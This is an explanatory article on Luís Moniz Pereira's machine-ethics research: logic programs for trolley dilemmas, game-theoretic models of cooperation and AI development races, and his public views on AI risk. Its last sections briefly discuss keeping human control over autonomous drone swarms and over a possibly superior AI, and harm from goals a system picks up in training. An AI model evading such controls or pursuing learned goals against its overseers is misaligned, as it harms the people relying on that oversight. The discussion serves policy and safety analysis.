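Pereira and Saptawijaya added variants with rocks to test how flexible the model was. When both a man and a rock are beside Ian, the program selects pushing the rock, and nobody dies. In another variant, either a man or a rock is beside him. They kept the constraint for this variant but had to replace the ranking rule, because the usual rule would have compared scenarios from two different situations and ruled out watching even when only the man was there.

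### Did the computer give the same answers as people?

Pereira and Saptawijaya expanded the paper for a journal, and the new version, *Modelling morality with prospective logic*, went online on 27 August 2009. Within a week the Portuguese press reported that the computer had given the same answers a human would. R&D World was more cautious and described the work as a way to begin programming morality into a computer.

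The press claim is correct for the six standard cases when double effect is the rule. But Pereira and Saptawijaya ran no experiment with people. They had one majority verdict per case, and they chose double effect because earlier research had found that it fitted those verdicts, so a program that applied the doctrine correctly was bound to match them. The match is good evidence that they encoded the doctrine correctly, but very little evidence that the computer reasons about morality as people do. To show that, the program would have had to match people on dilemmas that weren't used to choose the rule.

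In the journal version, Pereira and Saptawijaya still wrote that their results complied with what most people judge, but the loop case is an exception. Most people reject diverting the trolley in that case, while most moral philosophers apparently accept it. The philosopher Frances Kamm defends it with a doctrine of triple effect, which distinguishes acting in order to cause a harm from acting because the harm will occur. Under this doctrine, Ned may divert the trolley because it will hit a man already on the loop, but he may not push a man onto an empty loop. Pereira and Saptawijaya changed their definition of intentional killing to cover only the pushing, and the program then diverted the trolley when the man was already there.

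The programmers also largely decided what counts as a means. In the bystander program, they wrote the label for an unintended death into the rule. In most of the other programs, a killing is intentional if a person is the heavy object that stops the trolley. This test works well for trolley cases but would be useless for judging a bombing or a medical decision.

Their stated aim, more modest than the headlines suggested, was a toolkit for writing down "arbitrarily chosen moral rules". They considered a decision appropriate if it matched the majority's under the principle of double effect, and the experiment succeeded by that standard.

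### Counterfactuals

They later found a more general way to tell a means from a side effect. *Conterfactual in Critical Morality* (2015), a short summary of the method, uses two wartime examples. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy into ending the war. A tactical bomber destroys a military target, which will end the war, and foresees that the same number of civilians nearby will die. The method tests whether the war would still have ended if the civilians had not died. In the terror bomber's case it would not have, so the deaths are a means and the doctrine forbids the bombing. In the tactical bomber's case it would have, so the deaths are a side effect.

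Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, apply this to a trolley on a foggy day. The side track loops back towards the five, but the agent can see only part of it and takes it to be straight. In simplified form:

```
saved :- diverted, straight.
saved :- diverted, loop, hit(man).
hit(man) :- diverted.
straight :- foggy.
loop :- not foggy.
foggy.
```

The agent diverts the trolley, and the five survive. To test whether the man's death was a means, the program keeps the diversion fixed, makes `hit(man)` false through a temporary update, and checks whether `saved` still holds. It does, by the top line, so the death was a side effect and the action was permissible. When the fog lifts, the update `not foggy` overrides the old fact, as the zoo's correction did for Tweety, and the agent now knows that the track loops. The program repeats the test, and `saved` fails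 without `hit(man)`, so diverting the trolley is impermissible given what the agent knows now. The agent can still justify its choice, because the action was permissible given what it knew at the time.

This is an advance on the 2007 program because no rule labels the death as intentional, and the program works out the death's role from the causes. But the result can depend on how someone describes the action. In another example, the man on the track is too light to stop the trolley, so the agent pushes a heavy cart onto the track and only afterwards learns that there was a heavy man inside. Saptawijaya and Pereira treat his death as necessary for saving the five, but they excuse the agent under triple effect because it pushed the cart and not the man. Since that test doesn't depend on when the agent found out, an agent that had known about the man all along would also pass.

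### *Programming Machine Ethics*

In his doctoral thesis, *Machine ethics via logic programming* (2015), Saptawijaya argued that earlier logic programs for ethics had left out features of logic programming that moral reasoning seems to need. Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Programming Machine Ethics* followed in February 2016. One part of the book covers the moral reasoning of an individual, and another uses evolutionary game theory to study cooperation in groups. The two men's contributions are hard to separate, but Saptawijaya is the first author of the papers on storing and reusing the results of abduction and updates, and Pereira is the first author of most of the papers on moral models, which suggests a rough division of labour.

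The work on individuals used three systems, including ACORDA, which ran the trolley cases. Another, a probabilistic reasoning system, handled a jury's version of the footbridge case, in which a man has died and witnesses saw the accused on the bridge, but nobody saw a push. The program estimates the probability of an intentional push based on whether the accused was running in a hurry and whether the bridge was slippery. It returns a guilty verdict only if that probability meets a standard of 0.95, and new evidence can reverse the verdict.

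The newest system, QUALM, combined abduction, updates and counterfactuals. In one demonstration, a robot must rescue a princess by fighting either a human ninja or a giant spider. The robot's survival score is 0.7 against the ninja and 0.4 against the spider, and its initial rule requires a score above 0.6, so it kills the ninja. In the next version, the princess forbids it to kill humans. The spider is still too dangerous under the robot's own rule, so the robot abandons the mission. She then orders it to save her at any cost, so it fights the spider and dies. The robot can adopt new moral rules without being reprogrammed, but the princess decides which ones.

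Pereira and Saptawijaya also compared their method with a psychological theory that moral judgment comes from both quick emotional reactions and slower deliberation. They likened the constraint against intentional killing to the quick reaction and the counting of deaths to deliberation. The comparison is loose because the trolley programs have to work out an action's consequences before the constraint can rule it out.

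Robert Kowalski, an old colleague of Pereira's, praised the "well-crafted computer implementations" in *Programming Machine Ethics*. Welsh (2016), in *Luís Moniz Pereira & Ari Saptawijaya, Programming Machine Ethics*, thought the book went deeper and broader than any other on the subject, but noted that it was mostly about programming moral rules rather than deciding what they should be. Saptawijaya and Pereira agreed, writing that they were only trying to show that logic programming could express different moral views, not to defend any view or resolve the dilemmas.

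### Criticism of rule-based machine ethics

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues surveyed the field in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) and found only 49 papers, describing 48 ethical machines. They distinguished top-down designs, which start from an ethical theory, bottom-up designs, which learn from examples, and mixtures of the two. The trolley programs are top-down. The survey also describes a scale by the philosopher James Moor, on which an "explicit" ethical agent uses moral premises in its decisions and a "full" one can also make and justify moral judgments of its own, as humans do. The trolley programs are explicit agents because their moral premises are in the code. The foggy-track program can give a justification, but only in terms of a doctrine its programmers chose.

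Dyoub and colleagues found no existing approach, top-down or bottom-up, fully convincing. They favoured combining the two, using programs that learn logical rules from a few examples and state them in a form people can read and correct.

In a 2018 interview, Moniz Pereira said that machine learning "won't work for morality", because software that learns from accidents needs accidents to happen, and because it can't give reasons for its decisions. The second objection is much weaker now. Today's language models learn their conduct in training, without anyone labelling each killing as intentional or not, and they can discuss an unfamiliar dilemma and give reasons for their answer. Logic programs still have one advantage, which is that the chain of rules that explains a decision in ACORDA also produces it, whereas a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. But that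 chain is only as good as the rules, and someone has to write a new set for each kind of situation.

In *A machine is cheaper than a human for the same task*, Pereira (2018) said that no technique yet existed for certifying a machine's moral properties, and proposed a basic moral toolkit that programmers would adapt to each culture. In a lecture, *On Morals for Machines and The Machinery of Morals* (2019), he said that we don't know our own morals well enough to program them readily, and that it would be best to start with clear norms for particular places such as hospitals and libraries. He also said that nobody could program a robot to act morally in every possible future, so it would start with some guiding norms and have to learn others from feedback.

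## Cooperation, AI races and his public views on AI risk

The trolley programs dealt with one agent making one decision. Moniz Pereira calls this the "cognitive" realm of morality and distinguishes it from a "populational" realm, which concerns how norms spread among many agents. He uses logic programming to study the first and evolutionary game theory to study the second (Pereira, 2019, *On Morals for Machines & The Machinery of Morals*). He wanted to know whether abilities he had studied in single agents, such as imagining what would have happened otherwise, could help a population cooperate.

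His main collaborator in this work was his former student The Anh Han. Tom Lenaerts of the Université Libre de Bruxelles and Francisco Santos of Instituto Superior Técnico joined them on many of the papers. Han is listed first and Moniz Pereira second or last on the three AI race papers below that they co-wrote, so Han probably led the work on AI races.

In their method, simulated players meet in pairs, play a game and collect payoffs. Now and then a player compares its payoff, f_A, with another player's, f_B, and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))). β sets how strongly the difference in payoffs affects copying. If β is 0, the chance of copying is 50 per cent whatever the payoffs. If β is 1, a player with a payoff of 0 copies one with a payoff of 2 about 88 per cent of the time. Players also occasionally try a random strategy. The researchers then calculate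 how much time the population spends with each strategy.

### A deal before the game

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. A single defector among cooperators does best, so others copy it until everyone defects and gets 0.

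Han, Moniz Pereira and their colleagues studied what happens if players can make a deal to cooperate before playing. In an example with invented numbers, a proposer pays 0.2 to arrange the deal, or 0.1 if the partner is also a proposer. Anyone who signs and then defects pays the partner 1.5 in compensation. If the partner refuses to sign, the two don't play.

| Proposer's partner | What the partner does | Proposer gets | Partner gets |
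|---|---|---|---|
| Another proposer | Shares the cost and cooperates | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Open defector | Refuses to sign | 0 | 0 |
| False signer | Signs, defects and pays compensation | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Free-rider | Signs and cooperates, but never offers a deal | 0.8 | 1 |

The deal stops open defectors from exploiting proposers, but it stops false signers only if the compensation is more than 1.1. A false signer among proposers gets 2 minus the compensation, while proposers get 0.9 from one another. At a compensation of 0.5, the false signer would get 1.5 and its victim −0.7, and false signing would spread. The cost of arranging the deal must also be low. At a cost of 2, two proposers would do no better than two defectors.

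Compensation has no effect on free-riders, because they keep their word. A lone free-rider gets 1 from each proposer, slightly more than the proposers get from one another, so others copy it. If free-riders defect when nobody proposes a deal, they get 0 from one another, and the population settles at about eight proposers for every free-rider. If they always cooperate, they get 1 from everyone and gradually replace the proposers. Once nobody proposes deals, a defector can get 2 from every partner. Moniz Pereira and three colleagues called players who accept agreements without proposing them "a necessary evil" in the title of a 2017 paper, which Academia Europaea lists among his most cited recent work.

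Another paper from 2017 modelled guilt in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each guilt-prone agent counts its own transgressions. When the count reaches a threshold, the agent gives up some of its payoff as self-punishment and starts to cooperate. If agents do this with everyone, those without guilt exploit them and cooperation fails. Cooperation can spread if agents punish themselves only when a defecting partner also shows guilt. In *Da maquinaria da moral à moral da máquina*, an essay from about 2020, Pereira takes this as support for the idea that guilt is a useful product of evolution. The model shows that guilt could be useful in this way, but not that humans acquired it for that reason.

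### The race to build AI

In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019), Han, Pereira and Lenaerts proposed applying these methods to competition between AI developers. The players are development teams, which in each round either follow safety precautions or skip them to save time and money. The researchers suggested that rival teams could punish a careless one by refusing to share knowledge, damaging its reputation or even launching a cyberattack. An institution could instead give careful teams access to a shared pool of knowledge and shut careless ones out.

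The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, funded the work. In an interview for the magazine Visão, Moniz Pereira told Antunes (2018) that the institute had picked ten projects from 200 candidates and that "mine" was one of the ten. In his own English translation of the interview, he changed "mine" to a project on which he was co-principal investigator. Teesside University's page for *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019) lists Han as principal investigator and gives the funding period as November 2018 to July 2021.

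*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) sets out the basic model. For example, teams might race 100 steps for a prize of 10,000, with a team that skips precautions moving 1.5 times as fast. Two safe teams finish together and share the prize, earning 50 each per step. Two fast teams also share it but finish sooner, earning 75 each per step. A fast team racing a safe one takes the whole prize, or 150 per step. But a fast team may suffer a setback and lose everything, so its figures must be multiplied by the chance that it doesn't. The table leaves out the small earnings that teams make along the way.

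| Risk of a setback | Each team, both safe | Each team, both fast | Fast team against a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | 15 |

At a risk of 0.2, both teams do better by going fast, and the population comes to do so as teams copy each other. At 0.9, safety is better and usually prevails. At 0.6, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The teams would do better if both were safe, but each gains by speeding up, so they end with a payoff of 30 instead of 50.

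If s is the speed of a fast team, the dilemma occurs when the risk is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). For a speed of 1.5, the range is 0.33 to 0.78. Rules that enforce safety help within this range. Above it they change nothing, because teams already choose safety, and below it they make the teams worse off.

These thresholds apply when the prize is close. If the race takes a million steps, earnings along the way matter more than the prize, and safe teams do well over a wider range of risks. Han and colleagues found that regulators would then sometimes have to encourage risk-taking to raise average payoffs.

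### Pledges instead of blanket rules

A regulator would therefore need to know the risk before deciding whether to act, but nobody knows the risk of a new technology until it is in wide use. Penalising all unsafe development would be over-regulation if the risk turned out to be low. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021; published in a journal in 2022 with Moniz Pereira as last author) proposed pledges as an alternative.

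Before the race, two teams can pledge to be safe, and the pledge holds only if both agree. A team that breaks it is penalised by being slowed down. Its rival can impose the penalty, which also slows the rival somewhat, or an outside body such as the European Union can impose it. Nobody penalises a team that openly refuses to pledge. Teams that pledge are safe with one another but go fast against a team that refuses.

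The table shows why this works. At a risk of 0.6, pledgers get 50 from one another and 30 against refusers, while refusers get 30 from everyone, so pledging spreads. At a risk of 0.2, refusers get 60 from everyone, while pledgers get 50 from one another, so refusing spreads. The same rule leads to safety when the risk is high enough to justify it and to speed otherwise, without any official having to estimate the risk.

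However, the cheats and free-riders from the Prisoner's Dilemma reappear. Some teams keep their pledges but leave others to impose the penalties. If imposing a penalty slows the punisher as much as the offender, some teams pledge falsely and get away with it. The claim in the paper's abstract that outcomes are socially beneficial in every scenario of a short race is too strong, because in the dilemma range pledges reduce unsafe development but don't always end it.

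### Do the models apply to real companies?

The models' greatest limitation is that they measure welfare as the average payoff of the developers, so a finding that unsafe development is best for everyone applies only to the teams in the race. Han and colleagues found the same three zones when they let a setback hit rival teams as well, but counting harm to customers or bystanders would make safety worth enforcing at lower risks.

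In the basic model, a safe team also gets none of the prize when its fast rival fails. A real company might well win the market after a competitor's disaster, which would make caution more rewarding than in the model. Players in the model also learn which strategy is best by copying more successful players over many races, but a handful of companies may run this race only once, and a catastrophic setback would leave them no chance to learn from it. The models give good reason to think that the effect of regulation depends on the risk, but a government can't use them to determine which zone today's companies are in, because nobody has measured their inputs.

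Han has since tested a similar race on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and brought a higher immediate payoff, but added to the risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

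They had predicted that people would choose safety more often at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor was whether the opponent had just made an unsafe choice. Being ahead made people somewhat more cautious and falling behind made them less cautious, but that evidence is weaker, and both findings come from analyses the two researchers hadn't planned. These results are a problem for any policy based on the three zones, which are based on the assumption that behaviour follows the size of the risk. The results fit better with pledges, because players who respond mainly to each other have reason to value a rival's credible promise.

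The race work has entered the wider literature on AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites the 2019 research agenda, and Han co-wrote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) with Hammond, Chan and many others.

### From Prometheus to a society of castes

Moniz Pereira wrote about the dangers of AI long before he modelled them. In a magazine essay on myth and science, he compared AI to the fire that Prometheus stole from the gods. The essay dates from 1988 or soon after, since the newest item in its reading list is from that year. He argued that intelligent machines are no more dangerous than any other artefact, such as a medicine, and that a danger reaches a whole society only through institutions, which can increase or restrain it. But he worried that AI was developing faster than people's understanding of it, and he wanted money from weapons budgets to pay for more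 study.

In 2005 he was still relaxed about AI risk. When Curto asked about a revolt of the machines, he replied that no political party, trade union or terrorist movement was yet run by computers. He said that people who feared a robot would harm them could build another robot to restrain it. He accepted that computers would take some jobs, but said this was not the computers' fault and that society was responsible for dealing with it.

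By 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had warned publicly about AI. In an interview for GQ Portugal (Morais, 2015), Moniz Pereira said that any alarm should be about people who misuse AI to dominate others. He also suggested that some critics wanted research money for their own fields, and noted that Hawking had just obtained a large sum for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. This may be relevant to the critics' motives, but it doesn't address their warnings.

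In the same interview he said that autonomous weapons posed a new problem. He called the idea of always keeping a human in control of their decisions "utopian", because the behaviour of a swarm of attacking drones, like that of an ant colony, emerges from many small interactions that nobody can control. He proposed building ethics into the software, which was his own field of research. He added that the law was far behind on both robots and financial software.

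Moniz Pereira was much more pessimistic in a 2018 interview with Visão. That April, he had joined 55 other academics in calling for a boycott of a South Korean university over a project to develop autonomous war robots. He pointed out that an atomic bomb takes very complicated technology, whereas anyone can get a drone. He also predicted that within the century society would divide into castes, with the owners of robots and software at the top, then those who manage the machines, and the exploited at the bottom. Professionals would wait for a call offering three hours' work. Most people would live at the edge of survival, and robots would protect the rich when the poor rebelled.

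In his lecture in Loulé the following February, he proposed that software that replaces a worker should pay the taxes the worker used to pay. He also wanted national ethics bodies for AI, like the existing ones for bioethics. He said the question of whether machines would overcome us distracted from the present danger of giving too much power to simple machines that can't explain their decisions about jobs, medical care or prison sentences.

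He developed these ideas in *Machine Ethics: From Machine Morals to the Machinery of Morality* (2020), a book he wrote with António Barata Lopes, and in the essay from about the same time. There he wrote that the danger of AI was not a "Terminator". He considered software more dangerous than robots because it copies itself and spreads easily, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that all artefacts are equally dangerous. He also wanted machines that could refuse an immoral order.

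In the essay, Moniz Pereira argued firmly for regulation. He objected to letting makers of driverless cars test their own products, and cited the Boeing 737 Max crashes as a warning, because the American regulator had left quality checks to Boeing. He also distrusted private auditors, since they may depend on the companies they inspect. But he didn't mention his own research finding that safety rules can do harm when the risk is low.

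His figures on jobs should also be read with care. He wrote that reports by McKinsey, the OECD and others pointed to 15 to 20 per cent additional unemployment by 2030 because of AI. In Loulé he had quoted McKinsey as saying that 3 to 14 per cent of the world's workers would have to change their type of work, which is not the same as being unemployed.

Over three decades, Pereira held that the danger lies in what people and institutions do with AI, but he became less confident that society would cope. In 2005 he left it to civilisation to solve the problem of job losses. By 2018 he expected them to lead to revolt unless society shared its wealth differently. He also moved from general calls for study to more specific proposals for taxes, regulators and a new social contract.

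Pereira gave his latest traceable interview, on the morality of AI systems, in writing in October 2021. He sent the full text to Portuguese AI researchers because the journalist had used only a small part (Pereira 2022, *colaboração imprensa Notícias Magazine*). The interview took place a year before ChatGPT, and no later statement by him on language models has been found, though he may well have made one. His last known view of the technology behind them is from the essay, where he called deep learning programs simplistic and said that serious AI was still to come. In 2018 he had listed arguing and proving theorems, both of which AI systems now do, among the things that everyday AI mostly lacked.

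### The case for human control

A commander can keep human control of a drone swarm without steering every drone, by deciding whether to launch it, limiting where and for how long it may attack, and keeping a way to call it back. Moniz Pereira's objection is strongest when the enemy jams communications, because then nobody can call the swarm back, but the commander can still set the limits before launch. His own later statements also suggest that his alternative, ethical software, was not ready to replace human control. He said in 2018 that no technique could certify a machine's moral properties, and in 2019 that people can answer for their decisions in ways that algorithms can't.

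He also had less reason to dismiss the danger from AI systems themselves than his interviews suggest. In the research agenda they presented in January 2019, he and his co-authors warned that the first AI with general abilities would probably be extremely powerful and might not be friendly to humans if its makers failed to control it properly. Less than a month later, in Loulé, he called such questions a distraction. They may have been a distraction in 2019 for someone worried about algorithms in courts and hospitals. But a system can do harm that nobody intended, through goals or habits it picked up in training, and misuse doesn't explain such harm.

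Luís Rita, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, takes the opposing view in a Portuguese newspaper article, *O cérebro está a construir o seu sucessor* (Rita, 2026), though he was not replying to Moniz Pereira. He argues that nobody can govern a potentially superior system just by asking it to have good intentions. He wants people to define what it may do, separate functions, check its results, keep its actions traceable and preserve an effective human veto. Moniz Pereira's idea of one robot restraining another could be part of such a scheme, but someone would still have to check the robot doing the restraining. A veto may also come too late for a fast machine, so defining what it may do matters more, because people can do that before it acts and without trusting its morals.
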